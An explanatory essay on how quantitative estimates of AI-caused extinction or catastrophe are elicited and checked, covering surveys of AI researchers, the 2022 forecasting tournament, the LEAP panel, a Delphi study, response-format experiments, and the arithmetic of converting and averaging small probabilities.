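# Checking Agreement Between Elicitation Methods Before Publishing Quantitative AI Risk Estimates

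## What an AI risk estimate is and why a second method is needed

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause some stated catastrophe, most often human extinction. No such event has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and the published figures come from asking people what they think. One of these figures set off a public dispute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He called the risk from existing models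 "low" but worried about rapid advances and self-improvement, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Much of the criticism was about the number itself. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objected to presenting subjective hunches as objective statistics. ("P(doom)" is industry shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies both expertise and evidence, and that there is little of either here, whereas epidemiologists arguing about COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms.

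*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) makes a milder version of the complaint, on a forum where such numbers are common. It grants that among insiders "20%" means something close to "unlikely but far from impossible". But most other people see probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where the numbers come from a procedure, and they assume this number does too. If a financial adviser told a client that the chance of ruin was 0.05% and later admitted to guessing, the client would feel cheated even if the guess was sincere.

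The critics are right about where the numbers come from, but a sincere report of belief can still be useful if the belief is reasonably settled. If the same people answer 5% to one version of a question and one in a million to another, they don't have a settled belief to report, and a publisher who used only one version would not discover this.

### Subjective probability and the target event

A subjective probability is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who says 10% considers the event as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) contrast this kind of probability with two better-founded kinds. Insurers estimate risk inductively, from the accident records of similar drivers. Astronomers can partly deduce the risk of a large asteroid impact, because a physical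 model links the size of impacts to their frequency and thousands of small impacts are on record. AI extinction has neither a comparable class of past events nor a trusted model, so estimates of its probability rest on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates are unreliable and lack justification, and that governments should not act on them, though they do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

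Other fields have long used expert judgement when data are lacking. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity, often as probability distributions, and warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for scientific research. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal elicitation as one of the only options when policy must be made before the evidence is conclusive.

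The elicitation method is the full procedure for obtaining a judgement. It covers the wording of the question, the response format (a percentage, "1 in X", a slider, bins or a comparison), any examples shown, and any discussion or feedback. The target event is the outcome whose probability respondents estimate. The question must specify the outcome's severity, its cause, the date by which it happens, and the condition under which it happens. Hubinger's sentence and its retellings show how easily each of these details can be lost or changed.

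He was clear about severity, specifying all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted by Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) reasonably asked what would be similarly bad to extinction. Fortune (2026) ended its quotation before the parenthesis, so its readers saw a narrower event than Marks had described. The word "doom" is no more precise. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

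As GDN Online pointed out, Hubinger did not spell out how AI would cause extinction. A respondent might or might not count extinction from a pathogen that a person designs with AI's help, and their estimate could depend heavily on that choice.

The horizon was ten years, which runs to 2036. Shendruk restated it as "by 2030", cutting it to about four.

Hubinger's sentence stated no condition, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added "without proper safeguards". The headline also changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Conditions can change an estimate considerably. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of arriving by a given date, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does arrive, can truthfully report either a 20% risk conditional on arrival or a 10% unconditional risk (ignoring extinction by lesser systems).

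Wright also recalls that Hubinger once put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That need not conflict with "more than 10%", which is a lower bound that 80% satisfies. Existential risk also usually includes outcomes that people survive, such as permanent loss of control, and the earlier figure had no ten-year limit. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a table from Simon Fraser University, warns that conditions, horizons and definitions of doom vary between entries. A difference between two methods' estimates is a disagreement only if both methods elicit the same probability.

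### Converting and summarising the numbers

Even with the target event fixed, the same probability can take several forms. If the probability is p, the odds are p to 1 − p, and in "1 in X" the X is 1/p. So 5% is 1 in 20, at odds of 1 to 19. An annual rate needs an assumption. If the risk r is the same every year for T years, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^T, and therefore r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). For 5% over 75 years:

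r = 1 − 0.95^(1/75) ≈ 0.00068, or about 0.07% a year.

| Probability over 75 years | Odds | "1 in X" | Constant annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 in 10 | 0.14% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1 in 20 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 in 100 | 0.013% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00013% |

For small probabilities, dividing by the number of years gives almost the same result. For large ones, it gives too low an annual rate. A probability of 80% over 75 years is 2.1% a year, but division gives 1.1%. The time horizon also matters a lot. A 10% probability over one decade is about 1.05% a year, and that rate would give a probability of roughly 55% over 75 years.

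A constant annual rate is a fair approximation for a hazard like a volcano. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, puts the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone at about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years, or about 1 in 700,000 a year. But a constant rate poorly describes Hubinger's view, in which present risk is low and the danger lies in future systems. An annual rate for AI is best read as a restatement of the total, not as an estimate for any particular year.

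When many people answer, the choice of how to summarise their answers can matter as much as the choice of question. Suppose five people give the made-up answers 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 12.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the two highest answers. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is 0.87%. If the lowest answer were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the median would not change and the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.14%. A single answer of zero would make it zero. Readers therefore learn little from a figure for "the average expert" unless they know which average was used.

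Such spreads are realistic. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. He attributes this partly to small probabilities having no natural floor. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits the possible error. A guess about extinction has no comparable limits, so it can be too high or too low by a factor of a million.

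Comparisons of small probabilities use factors of ten, or orders of magnitude, because percentage points can hide large differences in stakes. Risks of 1% and 0.01% are less than one percentage point apart, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people without quantitative training tend to regard both as "insignificantly small". Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk amounts to more than eighty million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk to about eight hundred thousand. Near the top of the scale, odds are more useful, because 99% and 99.99% are almost the same probability of doom, but the chance of survival is a hundred times smaller in the second case.

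### Why nobody can simply wait and see

The usual test of a forecaster is the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert prediction accountable by insisting on an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that for the death of all humans this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". If the event happens, nobody is left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the outcome provides very little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one person gives extinction within a decade a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the decade passes safely. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. It also arrives after every decision that the forecasts might have informed.

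Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions shows that a forecaster's risk estimates are reliable. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another also knows it but never forecasts below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk, some of them enormously. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, a standard accuracy measure, or on the order of a trillion using the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

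Their conclusion that systematic overestimation of rare risks is empirically undetectable is too strong. The huge numbers come largely from the set-up, where luck differs between the two sets and only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter. If both forecasters were scored on the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, then by similar arithmetic the logarithmic score would separate them after about a thousand events. But an ordinary track record contains far fewer rare events than that, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to AI, so checks on an extinction estimate have to be indirect.

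### Convergent validity

One indirect way to check an estimate is to obtain it again by a different method. Convergent validity is the degree to which methods meant to measure the same quantity give the same result. Agreement here means that the values are close. Correlation is a weaker test, because one method's answers can rise and fall with the other's while always being a thousand times larger.

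In work by the Forecasting Research Institute that titotal quotes, a new response format together with examples of rare events moved the public's median estimate for AI-caused extinction from 2% to 1 in 30 million. At least one of those medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude, and a publisher with only one of them could not have known there was a problem. Agreement between methods is necessary because, without it, the figure depends partly on how the question was asked.

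Agreement between two methods does not show that either is accurate. Let t be the logarithm of the probability that a well-informed and unbiased judge would give, s the error that both methods share, and e₁ and e₂ the errors specific to each. The methods then give log estimates of t + s + e₁ and t + s + e₂, which differ by e₁ − e₂. The shared error cancels, so two methods can agree perfectly even when both are off by a factor of a thousand.

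Shared errors are easy to find. Daniel Morgan and colleagues gave 553 medical practitioners four clinical scenarios and found that they widely overestimated the probability of disease compared with objective estimates. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that the practitioners may have factored the harm of missing a diagnosis into their probabilities. If so, asking them for "1 in X" instead of a percentage would probably not have helped, because the inflation happens before the respondent writes down an answer. People who fear extinction might inflate their estimates of AI risk in the same way.

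Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates also share an error because of who gets asked. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Rewording the question would not correct this. Imitation is another source of shared error. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses 5% for some new risk, after which others anchor on that figure or defer to it until 5% becomes the moderate position. Their agreement is then not independent evidence for the figure.

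A second method is useful roughly to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Asking the same respondents for odds instead of percentages tests little besides the response format. A method that uses different respondents, or a model of how the catastrophe would unfold, can expose more errors. AI risk research has no standard procedure for such checks, and the techniques for them come from survey research, decision analysis, climate assessment and engineering risk analysis.

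### The forms a published estimate can take

A risk estimate need not be a single percentage. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question, then lets experts express their judgement as a probability, a distribution or probability bounds. Public statements about AI already take more forms than that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a single figure of 70%. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25%, and Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, gave a much wider one of 5% to 50%. Wright collects all three estimates. Each of these ranges describes one person's uncertainty, but the same notation can also stand for the spread between respondents or the gap between two methods. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a bound, a statement that a probability is at least, or at most,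 some value. According to Scribner, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which ranks the two risks without giving the size of either.

The remaining option is to give no number. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has said that the chance is above zero but that he has never known how to put an exact number on it. Valentine suggests a fuller answer, in which the speaker says that a hard probability would hide how deep the uncertainty is, but that the risk is still high enough to be the most important policy priority. He thinks this wording works but conveys hardly anything.

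## Surveys and panels: how experts and the public have been asked

Besides individual estimates like Hubinger's, there are group estimates, which researchers have collected in four main ways: one-off surveys, a forecasting tournament, a standing panel that answers new questions roughly once a month, and a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's answers and then revise their own. The results vary widely. The standing panel's experts give an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, while the Delphi experts give some kinds of catastrophe more than a 20% chance over about the same period. Much of this gap may come from the two studies' very different definitions of "catastrophe".

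### One-off surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey figure is 5%, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey had several versions of its extinction question, and respondents could type in any number. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

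The mean is three times the median, probably because a large minority gave very high answers. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, and that half added at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half must therefore have averaged at least 27%.

The question also defines its target event loosely. It combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who gives 1% to the first and 4% to the second answers the same as someone who gives 4% and 1%. It sets no date, so a respondent who expects nothing before 2300 can still count a catastrophe after that. Readers therefore cannot convert the 5% into an annual rate or compare it with a forecast for 2030.

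The figure is now three years old. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a consistent shift in researchers' surveys towards earlier dates for human-level AI, so their views on risk may have moved too. A one-off survey can't show whether they have. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That policy preference doesn't reveal how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might well want to slow down, while someone who puts it at 20% might believe that slowing down wouldn't help.

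### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, while the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

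The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments and could update once more.

The organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Accuracy is easy to reward when a question resolves within a few years. For events as distant as extinction by 2100, they asked participants to predict what other participants would say and rewarded those who came close. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question nobody can score, but it rewards them for matching the group's opinion even if the group is wrong.

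The target events were much tighter than in the 2023 survey. Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that at least 10% of humanity died within five years. The median forecasts for AI as the cause, by 2100, were:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% | 5.7 |
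| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Most of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would happen. The AI experts' extinction figure is a quarter of their catastrophe figure, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth, so the two groups held fairly similar views on how likely a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. This comparison is rough, because the medians for the two outcomes may come from different people. The choice of outcome also mattered almost as much as the choice of group, since moving from catastrophe to extinction cut the experts' figure by a factor of four.

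Months of argument hardly brought the two groups' views closer. The institute later ran a smaller exercise with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the organisers chose people from opposite camps, the 170-fold gap does not measure typical opinion, but it shows how much a small panel's headline figure can depend on who is selected. The institute also ran a follow-up survey of the public that tested the effect of response formats.

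### A standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked its members five or six forecasting questions roughly every month since June 2025. When Murphy and colleagues described its first three rounds, it had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts were computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. Because the same people answer each time, rather than a fresh sample, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds.

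Each question comes with background information, past data where they exist, and rules for deciding the outcome. Depending on the question, members give a probability, a single best estimate, or the three values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, and they explain their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90, and the median member of the public 29. Experts receive about $167 a survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations.

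For the accuracy prizes the institute uses proper scoring rules, which make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. For rare events, though, the incentive is very weak. A forecaster who believes 0.1% and reports 1% adds only 0.000081 to the expected penalty. Reporting 60% instead of 50% adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much. So a score of this kind gives people little reason to care whether a tiny probability is off by a factor of ten, even if the question resolves while they can still collect the prize.

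Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The panel defined a global catastrophe much as the tournament had, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Members estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from AI, both overall and in particular scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The scenario figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the overall figures come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

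| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% |

By 2100 the figures are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Anyone who quotes a figure from this table without its scenario could be wrong by that much, apart from any error due to the elicitation method.

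The written reasons also show that members interpreted "caused" differently. Members also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any source, and in the rapid scenario the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI. Some who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people could therefore assign the same probability to a pandemic and still give different answers about AI. Members also disagreed over whether an AI disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

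In a separate question with a far lower threshold, respondents in the same wave estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

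Careful question-writing hasn't prevented every problem. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an early result about AI progress scenarios after readers criticised its interpretation of the answers, according to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The Delphi method is designed to keep the benefits of discussion without letting the most senior or most talkative person dominate. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. The method has become common in this field. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024.

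Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 types of risk, including fraud, loss of privacy, weapons and cyberattacks, and AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add written reasons. In October they saw histograms of the group's ratings, the anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments, and could change their answers. The organisers repeated this in November. They pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

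Experts did not type in a probability of catastrophe directly. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, two of which were physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
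| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight kinds of harm included damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy, where "catastrophic" meant outcomes such as a total surveillance state or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The scale has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too big for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Six experts who tested the survey thought the original catastrophic threshold of $10 billion was too low, and the organisers raised it without adding a level in between.

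Experts rated the risks under two assumptions. "Business as usual" meant that organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations" meant that they made cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, both fell to 12%, but every risk stayed at or above 5%.

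An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, which would put 20% in the catastrophic level. This can't fully explain the high figures, because an even spread averages 3 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. But having five levels encourages people to put at least a few points in each, and even a few points is a lot for an event that may have a probability of one in a thousand.

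Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This interval reflects how much the average would vary between similar samples of experts. It doesn't account for an error that most of the experts share, or for the effect of the five levels.

The estimates for the 18 risks also can't be added up to give one probability of catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 were names for the same disaster, it would be 10%. The true figure must lie between these two, because the categories overlap (an AI-assisted bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon). The study did not ask experts for the combined figure.

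### Who replied

Everyone in these studies chose to take part, and people who already worry about AI may be more willing to spend an hour answering questions about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, acknowledges this possibility and tries to limit the problem by separating respondents who worked in academia, industry and AI safety. Readers can then see whether the groups differ, but they can't tell how the people who never replied would have answered.

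LEAP gives the most detail about its recruitment. The institute listed people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff of leading AI companies. Of the 4,013 people on the full lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. (The panel's 339 experts include people outside these counts, and members could recommend colleagues.) The response rate was 11% for the policy list and 3.5% for the industry list. Employees of top AI laboratories were 18% of the target group and 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about human extinction from AI is common, were 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents.

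To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones. In a made-up example, respondents with ties to effective altruism put a risk at 10% on average and everyone else puts it at 2%. If the first group is 28% of the sample, the mean is 4.2%. Weighting that group down to 14% lowers the mean to 3.1%.

In LEAP's first three waves, the weights made no meaningful difference to the results, but those waves covered AI progress, its use in science and its adoption. Ties to effective altruism probably matter more for forecasts of catastrophe, particularly since the institute also counted anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties. Weights also can't correct for things nobody measured. If worried economists reply more often than relaxed ones of the same age, sex and affiliation, the weighted figure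 will still be too high.

The tournament had a similar imbalance. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect differences in social circle and prior concern as well as in knowledge of AI.

Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations to the Delphi study, of which 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The other participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which no response rate can be calculated. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. Experts rated harm only for risks within their own expertise, so 120 were eligible to rate dangerous capabilities and 34 to rate environmental harm. This keeps out uninformed answers, but people often specialise in a danger because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge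 this, and also that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually concerned.

Members of the public select themselves too. LEAP's public participants came mostly from an online survey platform, where the institute invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the sample to match the US population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, income, education and party. The sample still consists largely of people who like forecasting enough to write out their reasons, and they may handle small probabilities better than most people.

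An extreme case of self-selection comes from a public event at Harvard University on AI and existential risk. The organisers gave the audience an adapted version of the 2023 survey question, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several differences besides the audience that could explain part of the gap: the new question added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded", respondents chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

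### Matching the target events

The same difficulty affects the two figures at the start of this section. The Delphi experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. A reader could easily conclude that one of the methods is faulty, especially when relying on short summaries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the Delphi study, leads with the finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes" and defines the term further down.

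By LEAP's definition, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity, which is over 800 million people. The Delphi threshold is one million deaths, and $100 billion in losses is enough even if nobody dies. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a month could qualify as catastrophic in the Delphi study and come nowhere near LEAP's definition. LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a much closer match:

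| | Delphi: catastrophic harm | LEAP: global catastrophe | LEAP: major harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity | At least 50 |
| Or financial damage | $100 billion or more | Does not count | $100 billion |
| Or other harms | Yes, such as democratic collapse | No | No |
| Period ends | September 2030 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Condition | No new safeguards | None | None |
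| Risks covered | One of 24 at a time | All AI risks | All AI risks |
| Summary figure | Mean | Median | Median |
| Result | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | 0.3% | 62% |

The dates still differ, but LEAP's members also estimated when a major harm event would happen. If one does happen by 2050, experts gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. They also gave a one-in-four chance for 2031. If that has the same condition, the probability of an event by 2031 is

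0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or roughly 15%.

The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition for 2035 but does not repeat it for 2031. If the one-in-four chance were unconditional, the answer would be 25%. The conditional reading seems more likely, because 25% and 50% look like two points on one distribution of dates. The 70-fold gap almost disappears on either reading, since the Delphi figure is about 1.4 times the first answer and a little below the second.

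The 15% is approximate, since it is the product of two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event by 2050 at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it happens by 2031, given that it happens by 2050, at 25%, 5% and 60% respectively. The medians are 62% and 25%, and their product is again about 15%. But the experts' own probabilities for 2031 are 5%, 3% and 54%, with a median of 5%. An analyst with the individual answers should multiply each person's two probabilities before taking the median.

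The similar totals also don't show that the two methods agree. They could be a coincidence, because several differences remain and affect the estimates in opposite directions. LEAP's event is easier to reach in that 50 deaths are enough and any AI risk counts. However, the Delphi event includes harm to democracy and privacy and assumes that nobody adds safeguards, which makes it easier to reach too. The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, as they did in the 2023 survey. Experts may also have added up losses differently. LEAP asks about an event, whereas some Delphi participants reasoned in their comments about yearly losses across the whole economy. At $20 billion a year, harm reaches $100 billion in five years without any single disaster.

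The tournament and LEAP are easier to compare, because both define a catastrophe as the death of about a tenth of humanity within five years. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting-tournament estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%, and LEAP's 0.3% is near the top of that range. But the tournament's forecasts covered about eight years and LEAP's covered under five, so 0.3% in 2026 implies a yearly risk about one and a half times that of 0.35% in 2022. The two also surveyed different experts, and AI had changed a great deal in the meantime.

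To compare the methods themselves, a researcher would have to ask similar people about the same event, date and condition in both formats.

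## Experiments that change only how the question is asked

The public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament came close to changing only how the question was asked. Respondents estimated the probability of the same events in two formats. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, a difference of a factor of 750,000. In experiments with other questions, the effect of format has ranged from none to a factor of about 200.

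### One survey, two formats

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates to estimate risks as percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the outcome in September 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

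| Public's median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The public rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI when answering in percentages, and twice as likely in the new format. Its estimate of AI's share of the risk therefore hardly changed, even though its estimate of the total risk fell sharply.

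By comparison, the months of argument in the tournament itself only halved the AI experts' median for AI extinction, from 6% to 3%.

The follow-up changed two things at once, the response format and the examples, so nobody can tell which of them moved the answers. It was also the second time these people had faced the question, and no comparison group answered twice in percentages. To separate the causes, a researcher would randomly assign people to four groups, each of which answers once. The results might look like this (the figures in the first column's second row and the second column's first row are made up):

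| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | 0.01% |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 15 million |

Here the format alone lowers the median by a factor of 50, and the examples alone by a factor of 500. If the two effects were independent, together they would lower it by a factor of 25,000 (50 × 500). The remaining factor of 30 would mean that examples lower the median more when people write "1 in X" than when they write percentages.

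Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about whether the format or the examples matter more. One expected the format to matter more, because people are used to hearing odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed swapping them, so that one group would see rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another would see everyday events as "1 in X" (1 in 6 for a die roll).

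There is some evidence that the examples influence the answers. Both new medians are within a factor of three of the probability in the newborn president example. Karger says that when the institute repeated the exercise without its rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. He isn't sure why. They may be bad at small probabilities, or they may be choosing the lowest number to say that the risk is tiny. In the second case, they do think the risk is tiny, but whoever wrote the list determined the number they gave.

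Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the lightning figure, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. The lightning figure helped because she had some sense of how the risk from stings compares with the risk from lightning, but hardly anyone has a similar sense for the risk of extinction.

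### Would experts move as much?

An employee of the institute, commenting personally under the same announcement, thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. This is plausible, but when Karger spoke in 2024 the institute had not tried the second format on either group, and no such test seems to have appeared since.

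"Less affected" could still mean a large effect. A commenter pointed out that the effect could shrink to four orders of magnitude for experts and three for superforecasters and still transform the results. The AI experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000, making the superforecasters the more worried group.

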